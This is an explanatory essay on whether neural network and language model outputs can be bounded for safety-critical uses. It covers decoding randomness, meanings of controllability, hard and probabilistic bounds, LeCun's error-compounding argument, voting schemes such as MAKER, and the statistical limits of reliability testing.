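# Can the outputs of neural networks be bounded for safety-critical use?

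## What a neural network's output is, and what it means to control or bound it

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives acceptable answers on a set of examples. Neural networks can find pedestrians in camera images, turn sensor readings into machine settings and, in language models, write text. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether they belong in safety-critical work, where a failure can cause death, injury or major damage. Some argue that networks are probabilistic, and that nobody can control a probabilistic component well enough to trust it with a person's life. Others respond that engineers can bound the outputs by mathematical proof, by restricting what the network can emit, by adding safeguards outside the network, or by limiting the probability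 of failure. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "probabilistic", "control" and "bound" each have several meanings.

### A fixed function

Once training ends, the weights usually stop changing. What remains is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns another list $y$. A network with one hidden layer computes

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ hold the weights and $\sigma$ is a simple operation on each number, such as replacing negative values with zero. Larger networks stack many more steps of this sort. None of them involves chance, so in exact arithmetic the same $x$ always gives the same $y$. Some training methods do inject randomness (dropout, for instance, sets some internal values to zero at random), but as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out, standard practice switches dropout off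 when the trained network goes to work.

The meaning of the output $y$ depends on the application. In a controller, it may be a flow rate or a steering angle that goes directly to the machine. A language model outputs a score, called a logit, for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the decoder, then uses those scores to pick the next token. Much of the discussion of random outputs is about the decoder rather than the network.

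### Where chance enters

The decoder first converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)},$$

where $K$ is the size of the vocabulary and $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the operator picks. It then draws one token at random with those probabilities (this is sampling), appends the token to the text and starts again. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case, a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action, and logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

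| Next token | Chance at $T = 0.5$ | Chance at $T = 1$ | Chance at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The columns differ only in temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token and a high one spreads it more evenly, but no positive temperature gives any token a probability of exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive. A denial is therefore possible at every draw, and in a real model so is every other token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands.

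Operators often shorten the list of candidate tokens before sampling from it. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, the agent above looks up the order about 76% of the time and escalates the rest of the time. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. At $p = 0.9$, it keeps three tokens and removes the denial. Both methods remove the lowest-ranked tokens, so a harmful token with a high score stays in, whereas masking removes tokens by a formal rule regardless of their score.

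This randomness is optional. Setting the temperature to zero makes most software choose the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Even with sampling on, the draw normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which repeats its sequence exactly when it starts from the same seed.

Greedy decoding should therefore return the same text for the same prompt, but on shared servers it often doesn't. Computers store numbers to limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models under greedy decoding on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests the hardware handles together). Across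 the twelve combinations, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a coarse 16-bit format and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of summation to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, September 2025) disputes that explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor gives bit-identical results, and a language model's pass from input to logits normally contains no step that depends on which thread finishes first. The software chooses a different order of summation for different batch sizes, and batch size varies with how busy the server is, so one user's answer depends on the server's load.

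The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a 235-billion-parameter model and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. On a smaller model, however, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions.

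The disturbance affects few token choices, at least where anyone has measured it closely. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices made by a half-billion-parameter model run alone and in a batch of 32. Sixty-two choices (0.19%) changed, all of them near-ties in which the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. None changed in 32-bit arithmetic. Because each batch shape reproduces its own result exactly, they describe the variation as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than noise. One model this small is weak evidence for general rates, and even a rare change can spoil a long answer, because every later token depends on it. On school mathematics problems, in a coarser number format, 53.8% of generated answers differed somewhere between the two settings before the researchers applied their fix. A quick test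 can also miss the effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one prompt whose greedy answer changed in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128. Still, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact repetition a tractable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit, and the Feynman experiment supports this.

Sensor noise makes a camera record slightly different pixels each time it captures the same scene, so a network that computes a fixed function can still return different outputs. If the inputs follow a distribution $D$, the probability of an output in some bad set $B$ is $P_{x \sim D}[f(x) \in B]$, where only $x$ is random. TU Wien Informatics' *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method, developed by a team at the university, that computes such probabilities for small networks by dividing the input space into regions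 simple enough to analyse exactly. The method requires too much computation for a network the size of a large language model. Language-model agents, which call tools and read the results, also receive varying inputs when a web page or database row changes, and fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this.

Even with sampling switched off, the order of addition fixed and a perfect sensor installed, engineers still do not know what $f$ returns on inputs that nobody has tried. Very often, this ignorance is what people mean when they call a network probabilistic. For example, Camacho (2026), a safety director at the software vendor Parasoft, writes in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems* that classical software gives the same output for the same input and that deep-learning models do not. But his evidence is that small changes in lighting, noise or context can alter the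 result in ways that engineers struggle to predict, and those changes produce a different input. A network that labels one picture "tank" and a slightly darker copy "truck" will still give each picture the same label every time.

Camacho's practical concern still holds after the correction. He describes failures in which the sensors, software and model all work as designed but the outcome is still unacceptable, often because conditions in use differ from those in development (distribution shift). The probability of failure here reflects how often bad inputs will occur, or uncertainty about how often they will, and repeatability doesn't lower it. If the highest-scoring continuation about Feynman had named the wrong country, the repaired server would have printed the wrong country all 1,000 times. Repeatability does make it possible to replay a failure and study it.

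### Three senses of "controllability"

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, a system is written as $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, u_t)$, with a state $s$ and an input $u$ at each step. The system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some finite sequence of inputs leads from the first to the second. The reachable set contains all the states or outputs the system can arrive at from given starting points and inputs. There are formal tests of whether prompts can steer a language model in this sense. Safety usually requires showing that no permitted input leads to a forbidden set of states or outputs. Controllability doesn't show this, because a system that can be steered to any state can also be steered to a forbidden one.

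ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's functional-safety standard for road vehicles (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), defines controllability as the ability to avoid a given harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", who may be the driver, the passengers or people near the vehicle. It is a parameter, C, in the hazard analysis, according to *Controllability* (2025) in the EU-funded glossary CCAM Taxonomy. Controllability can vary with the situation even when a network's weights stay the same. If a lane-keeping network lets the car drift slowly on an empty road, almost any driver can correct it, but few can if the car is beside a lorry and they have half a second to react.

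ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) address the operator's power to intervene in a joint technical specification, TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). To be controllable, a system must be able to present its state to a controller, meaning an authorised human or another external agent, and to accept and execute the controller's instructions, which then change its state. A system with opaque internals could qualify if it displayed its state and had a working off-switch. This is by design, because the specification recommends controllability for systems whose techniques cannot offer full explainability or verifiable behaviour. A system is out of control when it can no longer receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because a communication link has dropped.

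The lane-keeping network with a disengage button can thus meet the ISO/IEC conditions yet still leave the driver beside the lorry with no way to avoid the crash. The claim "neural networks are uncontrollable" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies what "uncontrollable" means. Industry uses the term even more loosely. The chip designer Arm takes controllability to mean reliability plus predictability, and adds that designers must bound an AI system's outputs if other components are to rely on them.

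### Kinds of bound, and a clamped pump

Any bound on behaviour needs a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable. Write $S(x)$ for the acceptable outputs on input $x$.

- A hard bound holds without exception over a stated set of inputs $X$: $f(x) \in S(x)$ for every $x$ in $X$.
- A probabilistic bound limits how often the output breaks the rule under a stated distribution: $P_{x \sim D}[f(x) \notin S(x)] \le \varepsilon$.
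- A bound on an average limits the expected size of the error, $E_{x \sim D}[\text{error}(x)] \le c$.

The token flips on shared servers show how the first two differ. Routines that fix the order of addition rule out flips from batching at every batch size, which is a hard bound, but only on flips with that cause. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried instead to train models to have a larger gap between the top two logits. Flips fell by 35%, but the remaining flips occurred at the same gaps as before, so the worst case did not improve. A probabilistic bound also no longer applies when $D$ changes, as it may when a device moves to another hospital.

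A small average error can include large individual errors. A mean dosing error of 0.01 units an hour could come from an error of 0.01 units every hour, or from no error for 499 hours and an error of 5 units in the next.

Suppose that a network reads a patient's blood glucose and other signs and sets the flow of an insulin infusion pump, with one line of ordinary code between the two:

$$u(x) = \min(5, \max(0, f(x))).$$

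Whatever number $f$ returns, the pump delivers between 0 and 5 units an hour. This hard bound holds for every input and any weights, including untrained ones, and a reviewer can check it without examining the network. The reviewer should also make sure that the code catches "not a number", an error value that can pass through a carelessly written clamp.

The pump may also kill the patient, because the limits allow a flow of 5 even when glucose is already low and the right flow is 0. Let $r(x)$ be the flow that the patient needs, somewhere between 0 and 5. The clamp guarantees an error of at most 5, the full width of the range. Narrower limits do not help much. A ceiling of 1 limits the overdose to 1 unit an hour, but a patient who needs 5 then gets at least 4 too little. With a fixed lower limit $a$ and upper limit $b$, the worst possible error is the larger of $b$ and $5 - a$. This is smallest,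 at 2.5, when $a = b = 2.5$ and the pump runs at a constant rate whatever the network outputs.

Bounding the output's magnitude is therefore easy, but bounding its error is hard. Guaranteeing an error under 2.5 requires limits that change with the patient. A claim such as "within 0.5 of $r(x)$ for every $x$" needs a way to state $r(x)$ and evidence that $f$ stays close to it on untested inputs. A designer who could state $r(x)$ in full would install that instead of the network, but partial rules are easier to state. For example, a few more lines of code can enforce the hard bound "Deliver nothing while measured glucose is below a set level", which removes the fatal case above if the glucose sensor is accurate.

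## The argument that language models cannot be controlled because errors accumulate

An insulin pump needs one number at a time, which a few lines of code can check before the motor turns. A language model's answer is hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and the model chooses each token based on all the ones before it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that this method, called autoregressive generation, makes language models impossible to control.

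The whole argument fits on one slide. LeCun (2023) was showing it in July of that year, and it reappears almost unchanged in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) and his New York University seminar *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025). Picture a tree that contains every possible sequence of tokens, with a much smaller subtree that holds the correct answers. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the text out of that subtree. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

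$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 0.1% and $n$ is 1,000, this gives $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A model that gets 999 tokens in 1,000 right would get most answers of around 750 words wrong. In a thread reposted on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun conceded that training can make $e$ smaller, but he holds that it cannot eliminate the problem. Cutting $e$ to 0.01% raises the chance at 1,000 tokens to 90%, but it falls to 37% at 10,000 tokens. LeCun concludes that these models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", that they "are not controllable", and that only a major redesign would fix them.

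When he says that language models are not "controllable", he means that nobody can guarantee that their output stays inside the allowed set. This is a claim about bounds, whereas a control theorist would use the word to mean steerable.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

Brando Miranda, a computer scientist at Stanford, accepts the algebra but doubts its assumptions about errors. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: $e$ is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun has acknowledged at least the independence assumption. His 2025 slide includes the words "assuming independence of errors", which the Harvard version lacked. He also told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson,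 2025).

Independence actually matters less than it seems to. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ leaves the correct set, given that every earlier token stayed inside it. Then for any model whatever,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-e_t),$$

because this is just the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. The exponential decay comes from setting every $e_t$ to the same value. If the $e_t$ shrink fast enough, the product levels off. With $e_t = 0.1/t^2$, for example, the first token is wrong 10% of the time, yet the chance of a correct answer never drops below 84%, however long the answer gets.

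Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that error rates do fall for most tokens. They separate "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and the preceding text largely determine. With $k$ key tokens, they estimate

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as context builds up. They cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text are key.

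That percentage alone doesn't make long answers more reliable. Suppose all the errors in the 1,000-token example fall on 90 key tokens. Each key token must then fail about 1.1% of the time to keep the same average, and the chance of getting all 90 right is again about 37%. The chance of a correct answer falls more slowly only if key tokens become rarer as the text grows. If their number stopped at 90, a 10,000-token answer would also have a 37% chance of being correct, compared with 0.005% under LeCun's formula. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that key tokens do become rarer, and say that nobody has yet measured $k$ and both error rates together on one benchmark.

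Error rates can also rise, because a mistake stays in the text that the model uses to generate every later token. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates the failure rate at step $t$ as $q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$, where $\bar q$ is the failure rate after a clean start and $c$ is the strength of the contamination from earlier mistakes. If both are 0.001, the failure rate at step 1,000 is 2.7 times the initial one. Nobody has fitted this approximation to data. Contamination raises the failure rate only after the first mistake, so it doesn't change LeCun's 37% chance of a flawless answer.

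### Recovery, and acts that allow none

A language model cannot delete a token it has already emitted, so *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes an early error as something the model cannot roll back. But the model can detect the error, write that the last line was wrong and continue from a corrected version.

Miranda proposes to describe this with a chain of two states, on track and off track. His post gives no numbers, so take an error probability $a = 0.001$ and a recovery probability $b = 0.1$ per token. If $\pi_t$ is the chance of being on track after $t$ tokens, then

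$$\pi_{t+1} = (1-a)\,\pi_t + b\,(1-\pi_t),$$

which settles at $b/(a+b) = 0.1/0.101$, or about 99%. The average lapse lasts ten tokens.

| Tokens so far | Chance that no error has occurred | Chance of being on track now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.0% |

Both columns of percentages describe the same process. The middle column gives the results of LeCun's formula, which do not change if the process can recover from errors. The right-hand column is the relevant one for a student who wants the final line of a derivation to be right, since an error corrected along the way does no harm.

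The figure of 0.1 is made up, but models do recover from some errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers inserted errors into models' reasoning and let the models continue. Every model corrected itself at least some of the time, including models not advertised as trained to do so. All but R1 still did noticeably worse than they had without the inserted errors. These results may overstate how well models correct their own errors, because the researchers supplied the errors. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes models that reliably fix an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the same error in their own output.

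Recovery is more dependable when something outside the model catches the error. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs. If Lean rejects a step, the model can back up and try another. Even crude retries help. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being flawless, ten independent attempts produce at least one flawless answer 99% of the time, and the checker can identify it. This requires a checker that can recognise a correct answer, which is available for formal proofs but mostly not for insulin doses.

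Miranda's post proposes running models with a verifier, plotting their success rate against output length, and checking whether LeCun's curve or the two-state chain fits better. The post contains no results. In *Why Energy-Based Models?* (June 2026), he wrote that a recoverable process "can fit reality far better", but he does not appear to have published the measurements.

Recovery does not help when a single wrong act is irreversible. Suppose a language-model agent runs the insulin pump and issues 1,000 commands, each with a 0.1% chance of being a fatal overdose. An agent that notices its mistake ten commands later has still killed the patient, and the chance of getting through all 1,000 commands is again 37%. LeCun's formula therefore applies to irreversible acts, with $n$ as the number of acts, even where it fails for tokens. A designer can exploit this difference between text and irreversible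 acts by treating everything the model writes as a draft until it passes a separate check. Discarding a rejected draft before any dose is injected loses only a few seconds of computing.

### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, a team from the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin published *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The team accepted that success decays exponentially with the number of steps, and tried to make the error rate of each step tiny. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In tests from mid-2025 that the team cites, leading models working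 alone could manage five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), after which their success rate fell to zero.

MAKER uses gpt-4.1-mini, a relatively small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and requests only one move per call. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. The software discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies past about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The software keeps sampling until one answer leads every other by $k = 3$ votes, then passes the position from that answer to the next call.

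The effect of the vote is easy to work out if only two answers ever come up, the right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$, and the votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. It contains some number $j$ of wrong votes and $j+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Flip every vote and the wrong answer wins instead, with probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. The ratio of the two is $(p/(1-p))^k$ whatever $j$ is, so these are also the overall odds that the right answer wins. As a probability,

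$$P(\text{step correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

A flawless run needs all 1,048,575 steps to come out right, so its probability is this number raised to the power 1,048,575.

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead required | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1 (a single vote decides) | below $10^{-455}$ |
| 99% | 3 | 34% |
| 99% | 4 | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote raises the chance of completing the whole task without an error from 34% to 98.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so Meyerson and colleagues think the method would scale well past a million steps.

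The run finished without a wrong move. It took at least three calls per step, or more than 3.1 million calls. The team estimates that using gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Asking for more moves per call would have been far more expensive, because votes count only when they match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely do. By the team's cost formula, using calls of 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move would cost more than ten thousand times as much as using calls of one move.

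This result counts against LeCun's claim that only a major redesign will help, because the model inside MAKER is an ordinary autoregressive one and all the novelty is in the software around it. But the Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. The researchers knew in advance how to divide the task into steps, and they put the strategy in every prompt. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. In a preliminary experiment, they had models work out for themselves how to divide the multiplication of large numbers into steps, and they call the results promising.

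The method also needs errors that do not coincide. In two trial runs over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, and when long or misformatted replies were kept, more steps had two wrong first votes than independence would predict. Voting amplifies the model's most frequent answer, even when it is wrong. If the model chose the wrong move 60% of the time on just one of the million steps, a three-vote lead would select the right move there only 23% of the time. The chance of a flawless run would then be at most 23%, and a larger $k$ would lower that limit.

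Repeated votes don't help if they are copies of each other, so MAKER takes only its first vote at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1. Even then, voting only removes errors that randomness causes. A model that misreads the units on a drug label will probably misread them on every vote. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classes MAKER's voting as "stochastic redundancy" and reports zero observed errors in the run. Voting provides a probabilistic bound, and only for tasks in which the independence assumption roughly holds.

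### LeCun's alternative

LeCun has not softened his view of language models. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported in July that he still considers them a dead end. He would have a machine search for its actions instead of generating them one token after another. In the design that he presented at Harvard and New York University, a perception module turns sensor readings into a compact description of the current state, $s_0$. A world model, which is a network trained to predict consequences, then computes the next state $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t)$ for any proposed action $a_t$. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

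$$C(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(s_t),$$

where $C$ measures how far the final state is from the goal and $G$, the guardrail cost, penalises dangerous states at any point along the way. Control engineers have used this scheme for decades under the name model-predictive control, and LeCun presents his version as identical except that the machine learns the model from data. The guardrail terms are immutable, so on his account the system is controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

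For the insulin pump, such a planner would simulate the patient's glucose under many dosing schedules and penalise any schedule that took it too low. This improves on the clamp, but a strong enough task objective can outweigh a finite penalty, so a guardrail is a hard bound only if the designer makes it a strict constraint. Even a strict constraint applies only to the predicted glucose, so a plan that satisfies every guardrail can still kill the patient if the model assumes a lunch that the patient skipped.

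A learned world model does not automatically avoid the accumulation of errors. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University in April, describes a multi-step planner that applies the model "auto-regressively in representation space". The planner feeds each prediction back into the model to obtain the next, so errors can build up just as they can in text. LeCun accepts that detailed long-range predictions become inaccurate or hard to compute. He proposes a hierarchy in which higher levels predict further ahead in less detail. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level would plan the airports and flights, and lower levels would plan the walk down to the street.

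Model-predictive controllers usually carry out only the first action of a plan, then measure the real state and plan again, so that prediction errors don't accumulate over the whole task. A language-model agent that reads the result of each command can also use feedback to recover from errors, which is the reply to LeCun's argument about language models. The better argument for his architecture is that it can check actions against rules people have written and reject bad ones before taking them. In the April lecture, he criticises language-model agents for lacking this ability, saying that they map states to actions with no way to predict the effects.

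There is little evidence that the architecture works outside the laboratory. LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, announced $1.03 billion of funding in March 2026, when it had no product or research results, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, told investors and the press not to expect a product quickly because the project "starts with fundamental research". In September, Michael Rabbat, the vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" but would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. The robot-planning work in LeCun's April slides includes systems from 2024 and 2025, before the company's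 launch. AMI Labs does not appear to have published a demonstration of guardrails in a safety-critical setting.

Researchers have become more precise about when a world model can be trusted. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) covers a May preprint by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who prove that one version of the architecture recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as position and velocity, if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution and the training data explores the possible states roughly evenly. They checked this on a simulated robot arm with two joints. The model recovered the joint angles with an $R^2$ of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, when the data covered the angles evenly, but $R^2$ never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from a controller pursuing a goal, which kept the arm in a narrow range of positions. In a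 second preprint from the same week, researchers found that current world models are brittle.

Records from hospitals and factories probably resemble the goal-directed data, because competent staff keep patients and machines away from dangerous states. A world model trained on a well-run ward's records would have very few examples of overdoses to learn from, and a guardrail against overdoses can be no more reliable than the model's predictions of them.

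## Why safety engineers say testing cannot establish the required failure rates

One way to find out whether a pump controller is safe enough is to run it for a long time and count the failures. In the early 1990s, safety engineers calculated that this would take hundreds of thousands of years for ordinary software in the most critical uses. They treated the program as a black box, so their calculation applies equally to a neural network.

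### One failure in a billion hours

In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures, which can destroy an aircraft, is fewer than one per billion flight hours ($10^{-9}$ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, defend this target as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system. An aircraft has many critical systems, and if it had 100, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophic failures over the same period.

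Other industries set different targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite a processor for urban trains that must fail less than once in $10^{12}$ hours. They say the target for surgical robots could be much less strict, because human surgeons make mistakes fairly often and a moderately reliable robot might make fewer. Some targets have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

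People also disagree about who should set the targets for AI. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that AI companies were replacing the risk thresholds established for nuclear and other critical systems with looser ones of their own, and that language models in defence systems should meet the established thresholds.

To see how much testing a target requires, suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is

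$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda n}.$$

If $\lambda = 3/n$, this is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. After $n$ failure-free hours, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To support a claim of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the system must run for 3 billion hours without failing. That is about 342,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 running day and night. If one failure occurs, the same claim requires about 4.7 billion hours.

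The same numbers appear in IEC 61508, a general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, which grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from one of the standard's advisory annexes that gives the operating history existing software would need at each level. The last two columns below convert the table's hours into calendar time.

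| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One unit | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 3 million | 342 years | 12 days |
| 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 4 months |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

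Testing is feasible at the lower levels for a product that sells well. A company with 10,000 insulin pumps in use would accumulate the operating hours needed for SIL 1 in under two weeks. Patients would bear the risk during the test unless the new controller ran alongside the old one without controlling the motor.

### Three shortcuts that fall short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli argue that software fails at random, even though it doesn't wear out, because its inputs are random. It therefore has a failure rate, as does a trained network. LeCun's formula then applies, with inputs in place of tokens. A program that receives $K$ inputs an hour and gets each wrong with probability $p$ has a chance of $(1-p)^{Kt}$ of running for $t$ hours without a failure. If a flight-control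 program handles ten inputs a second and its chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must be no more than $10^{-9}$, it can get at most about three in $10^{15}$ inputs wrong.

Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure per ten-hour flight would run for an average of $10^{10}$ hours before its first failure. Observing that failure would take an average of over a million years when testing one unit, or 114 years when testing 10,000. These times are longer than those in the table because this requirement is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. The paper then examines three ways to shorten the test.

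One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

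Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Almost no test would catch such a fault, but if its effects were catastrophic, its failure rate alone would be more than 20 times the aviation target.

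Another shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. This works best for systems that make few decisions. If each test takes a tenth of a second, and the target is again a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure in ten hours, Butler and Finelli's formula gives these expected times to the first failure:

| Decisions made in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
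| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |

A pump that sets its flow once an hour falls in the third row, and a thousand computers could share those 32 years of testing and finish in 12 days. Butler and Finelli had little use for this result because they were concerned with real-time systems such as flight controls, which make many decisions a second. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made it feasible to run very large numbers of simulated tests. They thought the main doubts would now be about the simulator and the program that judges whether each answer is right. If the simulated patients always eat on time, even a billion simulated hours won't show how the pump responds when a patient skips lunch.

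The last shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in $10^{12}$ runs. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure is about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, this chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

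In the best-known test of independence, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one team's program fails, another's is more likely to fail too. The same problem limits MAKER's voting, and two networks trained on the same hospital's records would share the gaps in those records.

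A feasible experiment also cannot show that versions fail independently enough. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that they fail together once in 10 million hours. A team that tested them for a century would probably see no joint failure. If the team then assumed independence, it would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 300.

### How much an observer may believe

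Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem with Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's initial beliefs with new evidence. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of a further $t$ hours without failure is

$$P(\text{no failure in next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 9% chance of running another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone who expects much better odds must have had strong reasons to trust the system before the test began.

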